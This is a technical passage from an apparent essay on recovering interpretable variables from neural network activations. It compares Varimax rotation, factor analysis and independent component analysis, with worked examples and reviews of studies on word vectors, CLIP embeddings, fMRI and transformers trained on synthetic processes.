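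In the six-coordinate example, the squared loadings in each original column are three ones and three zeros. Their mean is 0.5 and the mean of their squares is 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. After a rotation by θ from the original axes, the variance in each column is cos²(2θ)/4, which falls steadily from 0.25 at 0 degrees to zero at 45 degrees, where every squared loading is 0.5. Varimax therefore returns the original factors, possibly in a different order or with their signs reversed.

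But Varimax would return the same answer if the exam marks really came from a general ability and a separate leaning towards arithmetic, because the covariances would be identical and it would still select the loadings with zeros in them. It assumes that the true loadings are sparse (mostly zero or close to it), which we cannot test using the covariances alone.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had argued for this assumption since the 1930s under the name "simple structure". To spot cases where it gives no guidance, he plotted each pair of columns against each other and looked for points lying along two streaks from the origin, which the new axes should follow. He wrote that a plot with points spread evenly inside a circle "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn" (quoted in Rohe and Zeng). If the six pairs of loadings lie at 60-degree intervals around a circle of radius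 1, varimax can't choose a rotation either, because the variance of the squared loadings is 0.125 in each column at every rotation. On real data, sampling error would break the tie and the software would return a meaningless rotation.

Oblique rotation drops the requirement that the factors be uncorrelated. It replaces W with WT, where T is invertible but need not be orthogonal, and scales the new factors T⁻¹z to have variance 1. Suppose verbal and numerical ability have a correlation of 0.5, and each question still depends on only one of them. A model with uncorrelated factors can reproduce the covariances, but Varimax then gives every question a loading of 0.97 on one factor and 0.26 on the other. An oblique rotation can recover the loadings of 1 and 0 and the correlation of 0.5.

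A structured model usually includes relations between its variables, so the variables may well be correlated. Oblique rotation allows for this, but the second premise, independence, then no longer helps determine the axes, and the choice depends even more on sparsity.

Tuazon, Abubo and Olea (2026) point out in *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models* that a factor with only a few large loadings is still hard to interpret if the variables behind them have nothing in common. They propose choosing the rotation that gives similar loadings to questionnaire items with similar wording. In their simulations, this recovered the true structure better than the classical orthogonal rotations, provided that the similarities were a good enough guide to the loadings. The coordinates of an activation have no wording to compare.

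### Sparse loadings in a network

Loadings are sparse when each coordinate depends on only a few factors, and scores are sparse when only a few factors are active on each input. A network can have either without the other. An elephant feature spread over hundreds of coordinates has dense loadings, but its score is zero on most pictures. A single neuron that tracks brightness has sparse loadings but a nonzero score on every picture.

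Assuming sparse loadings means assuming that individual coordinates are special. Like the assumption of private noise, this is more plausible for neurons than for the residual stream. Rotating the stream would make sparse loadings dense without changing any score, so the result of applying Varimax to the loadings depends on the choice of coordinates.

If the assumption holds, the method can work very well. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (Brouillard, Lachapelle et al., 2024) tested PCA followed by Varimax on simulated time series. In the default setting, 10 hidden variables influenced one another from one time step to the next and produced 100 observed variables over 5,000 steps. Each observed variable depended on exactly one hidden variable, so the loading matrix was as sparse as possible. When that dependence was linear, the recovered variables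 had a mean correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones, including in tests with 5 or 20 hidden variables and with as few as 500 time steps. In a separate comparison on 10 data sets, PCA without the rotation generally returned mixtures of the hidden variables.

Heavy tails cannot explain this success, because both the noise and the hidden variables were Gaussian in the linear simulations. The zeros in the loading matrix must have fixed the axes. The hidden variables were not fully independent either, since some of them had common causes in the past. The simulations also favoured PCA because every observed variable had the same noise variance, in which case PCA and factor analysis find the same subspace. The researchers also gave the method the correct number of hidden variables.

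PCA with Varimax failed to recover the hidden variables when the observed variables depended on them nonlinearly. Brouillard and colleagues call their hidden variables causal because they affect one another over time. These variables also cause the data, so they belong to a structured model in the generative sense, and the result gives no information about whether a network computes with such variables.

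### Heavy-tailed scores can fix the axes

To assume that scores are sparse is to assume that each factor is absent from most inputs, just as most pictures contain no elephant and most sentences do not mention Ohio. This assumption does not depend on the coordinates chosen for the activations. If it holds, one can apply Varimax to the matrix of scores, with one row per input, without requiring the loadings to be sparse.

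The procedure that Rohe and Zeng analyse has three steps:

1. Centre the data.
2. Compute the top k principal components and rescale their scores to equal variance. The scores are now whitened, meaning uncorrelated and with unit variance.
3. Rotate the scores to maximize the Varimax criterion.

After step 2, the mean square of every column is 1, and it stays at 1 under any rotation. The second term of the criterion is therefore constant, so Varimax maximizes the sum of the mean fourth powers. For a centred variable with unit variance, the mean fourth power is its excess kurtosis plus 3. Varimax on whitened scores therefore maximizes the total excess kurtosis along the axes.

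To see why those should be the true axes, take two independent hidden variables with unit variance and excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, and rotate them by an angle θ. Expanding the fourth powers and using independence to remove the odd terms gives a total excess kurtosis of

(κ₁ + κ₂)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The second bracket is 1 when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees and falls to 0.5 at 45 degrees. If κ₁ and κ₂ are positive, the total excess kurtosis is greatest at the true axes. For example, if two objects appear independently, each in one picture in a hundred, the variables that record their presence have an excess kurtosis of about 95 each. A 45-degree rotation halves the total from about 190 to about 95. If the variables are Gaussian, κ₁ and κ₂ are zero and the angle makes no difference, which is the indeterminacy of factor analysis.

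In the earlier two-coordinate example, PCA returned the sum and difference of s₁ and s₂. After whitening, the two PCA scores are a = 0.707(s₁ + s₂) and b = 0.707(s₁ − s₂). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives 0.707(a + b) = s₁ and 0.707(a − b) = s₂. Varimax finds this rotation if s₁ and s₂ have positive excess kurtosis, even though their writing directions are 53 degrees apart.

Rohe and Zeng prove the general result for k hidden variables. They assume that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, that the hidden variables are independent of one another, and that each has positive excess kurtosis, which they write as kurtosis above 3. They also set every variance to 1, which loses no generality because the loadings can absorb the scale. Under these conditions, the rotation that maximizes the expected Varimax criterion recovers the hidden variables up to their order and signs.

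The reason is James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that stays the same under every rotation. Anderson and Rubin's result therefore depends on assuming Gaussian factors, and it need not apply to the factors in real data. Independent component analysis avoids the result by assuming that the factors are not Gaussian.

Sparsity is one way to meet the kurtosis condition. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time has positive excess kurtosis, provided it has finite fourth moments and is not always zero. A variable that is either 0 or 1 meets the condition if its rarer value occurs less than about 21 per cent of the time.

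Varimax can fail to find the independent variables when one of them falls outside that range. In the earlier example of four equally likely points, the independent variables each have an excess kurtosis of −2, and the dependent variables u and v each have −1. Varimax would choose u and v because their kurtosis is higher, since it selects sparser axes even when they are dependent.

High kurtosis can also come from a few outliers. When Rohe and Zeng applied the method to 300,000 *New York Times* articles, they computed 50 principal components and removed 12 because a small number of articles dominated them.

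### What the theorem requires of activations

The theorem about the expected criterion assumes that step 2 has found the right subspace. Rohe and Zeng also show that noisy data can be enough to recover the scores. As the numbers of inputs and coordinates grow at the same rate, the estimated scores on every input converge to the true ones, again up to order and sign. This result also requires the entries of the data matrix to be independent of each other given the hidden variables, which is the private-noise premise again, though the noise need not be Gaussian.

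Rohe and Zeng acknowledge that private noise biases the PCA step, but the bias vanishes as the number of coordinates grows. In that setting, factor analysis has no lasting advantage over PCA, because both can find the subspace and need the same rotation afterwards.

In interpretability data, a layer has a fixed number of coordinates, perhaps a few thousand, while the number of activations can reach a hundred million. If the variance of the private noise differs between coordinates, more activations will not remove PCA's bias, so fitting the subspace with factor analysis before rotating could be more accurate. The size of any gain depends on how widely each feature is spread over the coordinates.

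Independence is probably the harder condition to meet. If each text is in exactly one language, a variable for French and a variable for German are mutually exclusive and therefore dependent. Rohe and Zeng consider the extreme case, where each input belongs to exactly one of k groups, and show that their method can recover the groups if the centring step is omitted. Activations are likely to mix mutually exclusive variables with ones that can occur together, and neither the centred nor the uncentred version of the method covers this case.

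### Rotated word vectors

Researchers were rotating language representations before transformers became standard. Park and colleagues used skip-gram and GloVe to produce word vectors, each a list of 300 numbers, for 306,491 words from Wikipedia. They then treated each word like a questionnaire item. Each row of the resulting matrix represents a word, so a sparse row means that the word expresses few dimensions.

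To measure whether a dimension was coherent, they took its five highest-scoring words and added an intruder, a word from the lower half of that dimension that scored highly on another. They then divided the average distance between the intruder and the five words by the average distance among the five. A ratio well above 1 means the intruder stands out. Varimax raised the overall ratio from 1.26 to 1.48 for skip-gram and from 1.10 to 1.29 for GloVe. A related criterion, Parsimax, reached 1.60 for skip-gram. Oblique Varimax scored lower than the orthogonal version, at 1.40 for skip-gram and 1.22 for GloVe.

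An orthogonal rotation leaves the angle between any two word vectors unchanged, so scores on word-similarity and analogy tests did not change. The gain has to come from which words rank highest on each dimension. Before rotation, the top words on one randomly chosen skip-gram dimension were "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic". After rotation, the top words on a randomly chosen dimension were "pennsylvania", "ohio", "maryland", "philadelphia" and "illinois". However, the ratio is an automatic substitute for human judgement, and Park and colleagues did not ask people to pick out the intruders.

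### A rotation test on CLIP

The CLIP network maps images and captions to vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether these embeddings have preferred axes. They computed the scores with a singular value decomposition (SVD), the matrix factorization behind PCA, and scaled them to equal variance. They then calculated the average size of the excess kurtosis and the highest Varimax value that any rotation achieves.

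They applied a separate random rotation to each image's row of scores, which destroys any preferred direction but keeps the row's length. Repeating this many times shows what the statistics look like without preferred axes. The p-value is the share of these randomized copies whose statistic is at least as large as the statistic from the original data.

For ImageNet photographs, both statistics were far outside the randomized range. Two controls showed no such effect. The p-values for kurtosis and Varimax were 0.62 and 0.81 for images of random pixels passed through CLIP, and 0.55 and 0.60 for random vectors that had not passed through the network.

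CLIP's embeddings of photographs are therefore not rotationally symmetric, which removes one obstacle to finding unique axes. But the test does not establish that the hidden variables are independent. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not deal with noise that has a directional structure of its own. (They define kurtosis with the 3 subtracted for the test but then require it to exceed 3 for their version of the theorem. The proof uses the unsubtracted form, so the condition is again positive excess kurtosis.)

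They then extracted 50 concepts with Varimax and compared them with the raw SVD components. The published comparison has two examples, one picked by hand and one at random. The top images for one Varimax concept showed butterflies feeding, and those for the other showed screws. The top images for one SVD component mixed furniture with animals, and those for the other mixed screws with knitwear. Two examples out of 50, with no human ratings, are weak evidence that the rotated components are more interpretable in general.

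For this decomposition, unlike the test, they rotated the scores without first scaling them to equal variance. This keeps the concept directions perpendicular, so the method could not separate s₁ from s₂ in the two-coordinate example. It is also hard to reconcile with the poor SVD results. If concepts were uncorrelated and lay along perpendicular directions with different variances, PCA on centred embeddings would already find them without a rotation. The embeddings were not centred, which may explain some of the mixing, but the true concept directions may also not be perpendicular.

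Zhao and colleagues also tested the concepts by removing some of them. The task in the Waterbirds data set is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and CLIP tends to rely on whether the background is water or land. They found concepts whose best-matching captions shared a background but varied in species, set the scores of those concepts to zero, and rebuilt the embeddings. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose from 38.1 to 60.7 per cent. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts gave only 39.0 per cent, so nearly all of the gain came from the removal. On CelebA, where the task is to classify hair colour, the same approach raised worst-group accuracy only from 74.2 to 75.1 per cent.

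Removing the background concepts changed CLIP's answers in the predicted direction, so the experiment is evidence about the causal sense of a structured model as well as the generative one. It does not show how much Varimax contributed, because it did not include a comparison with removing background components from the raw SVD. And deleting several perpendicular components removes the whole subspace they span, so any other set of axes spanning that subspace would have given the same accuracy.

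## Independent component analysis: using non-Gaussian structure to fix the axes

Rohe and Zeng proved for Varimax that heavy-tailed scores can fix the rotation that the covariance matrix leaves undetermined. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes more generally that the hidden variables are independent and non-Gaussian, with heavy or light tails. If this is true, only the axes of the hidden variables give independent scores, so the fourth premise of the argument for factor analysis holds for ICA.

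### The ICA model

Hyvärinen and Oja define ICA with a model in which each of n observed variables is a weighted sum of n independent hidden variables. In matrix form, after subtracting the mean,

x = As

where s is the list of hidden variables and A is an invertible matrix, the mixing matrix. Column j of A is the writing direction of hidden variable j, and row j of A⁻¹ is its reading direction. In the two-coordinate example where PCA returned the sum and difference of the hidden variables, the writing directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Inverting the matrix gives

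s₁ = x₁ − 0.75x₂
s₂ = 1.25x₂

ICA estimates these weights from the activations alone, so it cannot determine the scale, sign or order of the hidden variables. Doubling a column of A and halving the corresponding variable leaves x unchanged, as does reversing the signs of both or reordering the variables and their columns together. Users therefore set every variance to 1 and choose the signs by convention. These ambiguities matter little for interpretation, though a food component may have its lowest scores, rather than its highest, on food words.

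### Why the axes are unique

According to *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, Comon showed in 1994 that if at most one hidden variable is Gaussian, the data determine the hidden variables except for their order and scale (including sign). His proof used the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which implies that a non-Gaussian variable can't contribute to two weighted sums of independent variables if the sums are independent of each other. So in any set of independent components, each non-Gaussian hidden variable appears in only one component.

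*A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* gives a more direct proof using second derivatives, and its idea is easy to follow with two variables. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent with variance 1. Their joint density is the product of their separate densities, so its logarithm is a sum, g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂). Any other pair of uncorrelated scores with variance 1 comes from turning the axes by some angle θ (and perhaps flipping a sign). Let y₁ and y₂ be the turned pair. If they were independent too, the log density would also split into a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, and its mixed second derivative with respect to y₁ and y₂ would be zero. By the chain rule, that derivative is

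sin θ cos θ × [g₂″(s₂) − g₁″(s₁)]

Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the bracket has to be zero everywhere. Since s₁ and s₂ can vary separately, this is possible only if g₁″ and g₂″ are both equal to the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, which makes the variable Gaussian. Both hidden variables would therefore have to be Gaussian, and if even one of them isn't, the true axes are the only ones with independent scores. (This version needs smooth densities, but a similar argument works with characteristic functions, which every random variable has.)

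Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, point out that the rule allowing at most one Gaussian hidden variable applies only if there are no more hidden variables than observed ones. A layer in superposition violates this condition because it represents more features than it has coordinates. Wang and Seigal work out exactly when the data still determine the mixing matrix. Even if the matrix is known, no linear formula recovers the scores, because an activation with d coordinates gives only d equations for more than d unknowns. Standard ICA returns at most d components for such an activation.

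### How FastICA works

To find the axes, an algorithm needs a measure of dependence. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) uses mutual information, which is the sum of the components' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is. Rotating the axes doesn't change the joint entropy, so the best rotation is the one with the smallest sum of separate entropies. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any variable with a given variance, so minimizing this sum means making the components as non-Gaussian as possible. The central limit theorem suggests the same approach, since a sum of independent variables tends to be more Gaussian than the variables in it.

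Entropy is difficult to compute from data, according to slides from the University of Helsinki, so ICA algorithms replace it with the average of a simpler function G, called the contrast function. Choosing G(y) = y⁴ amounts to using kurtosis, which is consistent but not robust, according to the same slides. For example, in a sample of 10,000 activations, a single score 10 standard deviations from the mean adds 1 to the estimated kurtosis. A popular alternative is G(y) = log cosh(y), which grows only in proportion to |y| when y is large, so the same outlier adds 0.0009 to its average.

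FastICA, probably the most widely used ICA algorithm, has the following steps:

1. Subtract the mean from every coordinate.
2. Whiten the data. Compute the PCA scores and divide each by its standard deviation, which gives a vector z for each activation.
3. Choose random starting directions of length one in the whitened space.
4. Replace each direction w with E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w, where g is the derivative of G and E is the average over the data.
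5. Make the directions perpendicular and give them length one again. Without this step, several of them could converge on the same component.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the directions stop changing.

Whitening reduces the problem to finding a rotation, possibly with reflections. If s and z both have identity covariance and z = Rs, then RRᵀ = I, so R is orthogonal. For 300 coordinates, this leaves 44,850 angles to find instead of the 90,000 entries of A.

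Step 4 is easiest to understand with the kurtosis contrast, where the update is E[z(wᵀz)³] − 3w, up to a scale factor. If w has weights q₁, q₂, … on the true axes, multiplying out the cube and using independence shows that the update replaces each qᵢ with κᵢqᵢ³, where κᵢ is the excess kurtosis of hidden variable i. Cubing makes small weights shrink much faster than large ones. With two variables of equal kurtosis, a direction that starts 30 degrees from a true axis is 10.9 degrees away after one round, 0.4 after two and 0.00002 after three.

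If κᵢ is negative, the weight changes sign every round but the angle shrinks just as fast, so FastICA can also recover light-tailed variables. If all the variables are Gaussian, every κᵢ is zero and the update returns the zero vector. Real activations are harder to fit than the idealized case. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) often found slow or unstable convergence on raw language-model activations.

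### The two-variable example completed

Suppose s₁ and s₂ in the two-coordinate example are each zero 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise √10 or −√10 with equal probability. Each has variance 0.1 × 10 = 1 and mean fourth power 0.1 × 100 = 10, so its excess kurtosis is 7.

The whitened PCA scores, a = 0.707(s₁ + s₂) and b = 0.707(s₁ − s₂), are uncorrelated but strongly dependent. If a is 2.24, exactly one hidden variable is active, so b is 2.24 or −2.24. If a is 4.47, both are active with the same sign and b is zero.

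Turning the axes changes the excess kurtosis as follows. At each angle the two scores have the same value.

| Turn from the PCA axes | Excess kurtosis, sparse variables | Excess kurtosis, Gaussian variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 3.5 | 0 |
| 15° | 4.4 | 0 |
| 30° | 6.1 | 0 |
| 45° | 7.0 | 0 |
| 60° | 6.1 | 0 |
| 75° | 4.4 | 0 |
| 90° | 3.5 | 0 |

ICA therefore turns the axes by 45 degrees. Its first score is 0.707(a + b), which in the original coordinates is x₁ − 0.75x₂, exactly the reading direction for s₁. The log cosh contrast gives the same answer. Its average is 0.375 for a Gaussian, 0.299 along the PCA axes and 0.247 along the true axes, so the true axes are again the furthest from Gaussian.

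PCA's axes are the worst possible choice here, because they weight s₁ and s₂ equally. Each axis is also a fixed point of the FastICA update, since cubing equal weights leaves them equal. This is one reason to start FastICA from random directions.

If the variables are Gaussian, every angle scores the same, but ICA software would still return an answer. In a sample of 10,000 Gaussian scores, the estimated excess kurtosis typically differs from zero by about 0.05 by chance, and the algorithm would choose an angle based on these errors. Running ICA separately on two halves of the data would reveal the problem, because the resulting axes would differ.

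### ICA and factor analysis compared

The University of Helsinki's list of papers, *Publications by topic*, describes ICA as a variant of factor analysis that, unlike classical methods, is completely identifiable. ICA achieves this by using information beyond the covariance matrix.

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) draws a similar contrast with PCA, which imposes independence only up to the second order (on covariances) and so has orthogonal directions. ICA's directions are orthogonal after whitening, but usually not once the whitening is undone. In the example, they end up 53 degrees apart.

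Unlike PCA and factor analysis, ICA with all d components returns the same scores if every activation is multiplied by an invertible matrix, because whitening removes the effect of the matrix apart from a rotation. The objection that individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role therefore applies to factor analysis but not to ICA.

ICA usually has no noise term. *Analysis of Group ICA-Based Connectivity Measures from fMRI*, for instance, applies a noise-free model to brain scans. Such a model assigns all the variation in an activation to components. ICA could therefore return the elephant neuron of the earlier four-coordinate example as a component, since its activity is heavy-tailed, whereas factor analysis with one factor discards it. This is an advantage if private variation carries features, but a drawback if it is noise.

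Noise can also turn the estimated axes away from the true writing directions. Suppose both coordinates of the two-variable example contain independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.4. The noise changes the covariance matrix, so whitening leaves the true writing directions 77 degrees apart instead of perpendicular, and no rotation of perpendicular axes can match both. The basic ICA model can't treat the noise terms as additional hidden variables either, because it allows no more hidden variables than coordinates. An activation with four coordinates, one factor and four private noise terms would need five hidden variables, but the model allows only four.

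Factor analysis can help with this problem because it estimates the noise separately. A combined method would fit factor analysis, compute the factor scores, whiten them, and rotate them to be as heavy-tailed as possible. The first step doesn't require Gaussian factors, since Σ = WWᵀ + Ψ follows from the covariances alone. As the private noise goes to zero, the posterior-mean scores become an exact linear function of the activation, and the last two steps are ICA within the factor subspace. When there is noise, the combined method has the advantage of separating shared from private variation before choosing the axes, provided the noise is private to each coordinate.

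But this gives little support to the original argument for preferring factor analysis, which was that it assumes independent factors. In the combined method, factor analysis provides the subspace and a model of the noise. The ICA step then uses the non-Gaussian shape of the scores to find the individual axes, which an interpreter would label, and it is the only step that uses the independence assumption.

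### Word vectors in seven languages

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) ran an early large test of ICA on language representations, which Liu and Han later cited when they applied ICA to language models. Yamagiwa et al. used 300-dimensional fastText word vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, with each language's vectors trained on a separate corpus. They selected 50,000 words per language and ran PCA and FastICA on each language separately.

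They used translations only afterwards, to compare the languages. For English and Spanish, they used 11,965 translation pairs to compute the correlation between every English component and every Spanish one, then matched components greedily, starting with the highest correlation. The matched ICA components correlated strongly with each other and hardly at all with the rest. The leading ones had recognizable topics in all seven languages, including first names, ships and the sea, plants, and meals. Choosing the best matches from 90,000 correlations will produce some high values by chance, but PCA components matched much less clearly under the same procedure.

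All the components in all seven languages had positive excess kurtosis. The median was 30 for English and 12 for Chinese, the lowest of the seven. Word vectors therefore seem to meet the non-Gaussian condition of the identifiability theorem easily. A search for non-Gaussian directions can find spurious ones with too little data, but here there were 167 words for every coordinate, and chance patterns would not recur across languages.

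The researchers also tested whether the matched components could be used to translate words. For each English word, they found the word with the nearest vector in another language and counted how often it was a correct translation, averaging over Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian. They repeated the test after randomly rotating and rescaling each language's vectors.

| Method | Accuracy, original vectors | Accuracy, randomly transformed vectors |
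| --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares, fitted to translation pairs | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Orthogonal map, fitted to translation pairs | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% |

ICA's accuracy hardly changed under the random transformation, as the theory predicts. An accuracy of 19.5 per cent among 50,000 words is far above chance, so a good part of the structure must be common to the languages. But it is also far below what a fitted linear map achieves, and "universal" seems too strong a word for axes that agree to this degree. (On another set of vectors, ICA reached 43.3 per cent, but those had already been aligned across languages.)

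Yamagiwa and colleagues trained their own English vectors and measured interpretability with an intruder test similar to Park and colleagues'. The ratio was 1.13 for PCA, 1.26 for Varimax and 1.57 for ICA. The gap between Varimax and ICA is surprising because they applied Varimax to whitened vectors, where it maximizes kurtosis and is itself a form of ICA. One likely reason is the contrast function, since fourth powers give a few extreme words much more influence than log cosh does. Another is the number of iterations, since ICA's ratio was only 1.42 with a limit of 100 but 1.55 with a limit of 10,000.

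ICA also concentrated a word's meaning in fewer components. "Ferrari", for instance, scored highly on one component for cars and another for Italian things. In an analogy test on the capitals of common countries, the researchers kept only the largest components of each vector and set the rest to zero. With one component left, accuracy was 57 per cent for ICA, 17 for Varimax and 3 for PCA. With ten it was 90, 44 and 37 per cent, and with all 300 every method reached 97. On analogies about currencies, however, Varimax did better than ICA with one component, at 29 per cent against 20.

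A word vector is the same wherever the word appears, whereas a transformer's activations depend on context. The researchers therefore also ran ICA on 100,000 token embeddings from BERT, an early transformer, and matched the components with those from fastText. On the component for ships and the sea, "shore" scored highly where it meant the edge of the sea and close to zero in "shore up". They also found matching components in several image networks.

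The same components recur across separately trained representations, which is evidence that they reflect something in the data. This supports a structured model in the generative sense. None of these experiments altered a component inside a network to see how its output changed, so they are not evidence for or against a structured model in the causal sense.

### Does ICA select for independence or sparsity?

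In 2009, Daubechies and colleagues argued that the ICA algorithms most common in brain imaging select for sparsity rather than independence. If so, finding interpretable components with these algorithms would not be evidence that the hidden variables were independent.

*Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues, 2013) describes the objection and responds to it. Daubechies and colleagues had tested the FastICA and Infomax algorithms on artificial images. Each of the two hidden variables was an image with a box of "active" pixels on a background of lower values. Changing the size of a box changed the variable's sparsity. Moving the box changed its overlap with the other box, which determined whether the two variables were independent. The algorithms did well with small boxes, even when the variables were somewhat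 dependent, and badly with medium and large boxes, wherever they were placed.

Calhoun and colleagues reply that changing the size of the box also changed the shape of the distribution. With medium and large boxes, the pixel values had two peaks and an excess kurtosis close to zero, so algorithms that rely on heavy tails had almost none to detect. To isolate this effect, they generated fully independent variables with the same distributions and averaged the results over 100 data sets with random mixing matrices. They also tested a very large box and a more flexible algorithm, ICA-EBM, which does not need heavy tails. The error runs from 0 to 1, and they consider values below 0.1 good.

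| Box | Excess kurtosis of the two variables | FastICA error | Infomax error | ICA-EBM error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The large box is better evidence for Calhoun and colleagues' side than the very large box, on which they put most weight. FastICA and Infomax did best on the very large box, even though most of its pixels were active and sparsity was therefore almost the lowest. This result is less convincing because the few background pixels are the rare exceptions, so the image is sparse if we measure from the active level instead of the background. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that sparsity depends on the chosen zero point. In the large box, the variables were not sparse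 and had almost no excess kurtosis, but ICA-EBM still separated them nearly perfectly. This must have been because they were independent and non-Gaussian.

Sparsity and independence also give different axes in the earlier example of four equally likely points. Varimax returns the pair of axes along which the components are sparser but dependent. FastICA with the kurtosis contrast converges on the independent pair from almost any starting point, because its update cubes the weights even when the kurtosis is negative.

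With sparse features the two criteria often agree, so the dispute is hard to settle on real data. If s₁ and s₂ in the two-variable example are never active together, but each is still active 10 per cent of the time, they are dependent. The true axes still have the highest kurtosis, 7 compared with 2 at 45 degrees, and much less mutual information, 0.02 bits compared with 0.72. ICA therefore finds the right variables even though they violate its assumption of independence, and its choice can be described equally well as the sparsest axes or the least dependent ones.

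Calhoun and colleagues are therefore right about ICA as a family of methods, but the objection still applies to FastICA as people use it on activations. If FastICA's components are interpretable, the hidden variables are probably non-Gaussian, and most likely sparse, but they need not be independent.

### Dependence between the components

FastICA returns the least dependent axes it can find, but some dependence usually remains. Oyama and colleagues measured this dependence in 300-coordinate English word vectors by averaging Sᵢ²Sⱼ² over all words, where Sᵢ and Sⱼ are the scores on two components. Since the scores have variance 1, the average is 1 if the components are independent. A value above 1 means the two components tend to have large scores on the same words. In the original two-variable example, the average is 1 along the true axes and 4.5 along PCA's axes.

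The most dependent pairs of components had related meanings and values of about 2. The value was 1.93 for dishes and beer, and 2.32 for DNA and acids. It was 0.99 for dishes and a component with words such as "statesman" and "astronomer". The words that contributed most to a high value usually belonged to both topics, such as "ribose" and "deoxyribose" for DNA and acids.

To test the link between dependence and meaning more systematically, the researchers took 100 components and asked GPT-4o mini which of two other components was more closely related to each. It chose the most dependent component in 69 per cent of comparisons and a randomly selected, weakly dependent one in 27 per cent. With the fifth most dependent component in place of the most dependent, the figures were 56.5 and 40.5 per cent.

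A value of 2 indicates a fairly weak dependence. If both components have an excess kurtosis of 20, their squared scores each have a variance of 22, so the correlation between the squares is 1/22, or about 0.05. The dependence is small on average and concentrated in a few words that express both components strongly.

It still contradicts the second premise, that the hidden variables are independent. Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, gives the example of facial hair and gender, which are naturally dependent. A model that treats them as independent would generate bearded women as often as bearded men. The separate variables may be good ones, but the model leaves out the relation between them. Similarly, ICA can return sensible components for dishes and for beer without representing that they tend to occur together. A structured model of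 the vocabulary would have to add that relation.

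## Are the variables in activations linear and independent?

Oyama and colleagues found a slight dependence between ICA components. It could come from the hidden variables or from the method, and it is hard to tell which when the true variables are unknown. Shai and colleagues avoid this problem by using synthetic sequences, which allow a direct test of the first premise, linearity. In some of their experiments the processes also depend on one another, which bears on the second premise, independence.

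### Five known factors

To predict the next token, which combines one symbol from each of the five hidden processes, a network has to infer the state of each process from the tokens so far. The context rarely settles the state, so the useful quantity is a belief, meaning the probabilities of the three possible states given the context. Three probabilities that add up to 1 contain two free numbers, so a belief is a point in a triangle. (Two of the five processes have no ordinary three-state description, but their beliefs also consist of two numbers.)

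A network could represent these beliefs in two ways. A joint representation has a probability for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, which takes 242 dimensions. A factored representation has a separate belief about each of the five processes, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. When the processes are independent, the probability of a combination is the product of five separate probabilities, so the ten numbers determine all 243 joint probabilities and both representations predict equally well.

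Shai and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, and counted how many principal components were needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. The count should be 10 if the representation is factored and 135 if it is joint. It was about 100 before training and settled at 11. Networks with 480 dimensions, which have room for the full joint representation, gave similar results. A linear regression from the activations also recovered all five beliefs accurately.

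The first premise therefore holds well in these networks, though the variables are beliefs about the processes, not their actual states. Someone looking for a component that means "process 2 is in state 1" would find directions that track how probable that is.

### The vary-one analysis

Ten dimensions could still hold five overlapping beliefs. To find out where each process is represented, Shai and colleagues used what they call a vary-one analysis:

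1. Choose one process. Fix the symbols of the other four, and generate many sequences in which only the chosen process varies.
2. Subtract the mean activation of these sequences, which removes the contribution of the four fixed processes.
3. Repeat with many other fixed settings, pool the results and apply PCA. The top components span a candidate subspace for the chosen process.

At the 95 per cent threshold, the dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and the pooled data from all five needed 12 dimensions. The closeness of these totals shows only that the subspaces share few directions, though Shai and colleagues treat it as a sign that they are orthogonal. Subspaces can share no directions without being orthogonal. For example, the writing directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier two-coordinate example each span one dimension and together span two, but the angle between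 them is 53 degrees, not 90.

Their other measure, the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, is better evidence. It is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. During training it fell sharply for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the first two components of each process. Each process therefore has about two dimensions that are nearly perpendicular to those of the others.

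### Could PCA, factor analysis or ICA find the subspaces?

The vary-one analysis requires control over the hidden processes, and the regression requires prior knowledge of the beliefs. Neither is available for natural text. Shai and colleagues write that finding such subspaces without supervision will require new tools. They did not try factor analysis or ICA.

PCA easily finds the space that all five beliefs together span. It can separate the processes only if their variances differ, and there is little reason to expect this, since the three three-state processes have identical parameters. PCA did better than expected on the token embeddings, the vectors that the network assigns to tokens before its first layer, where successive pairs of components grouped the tokens by the symbols of different processes. Factor analysis would also find the common space, but it would leave the 45 rotation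 angles of its ten factors undetermined.

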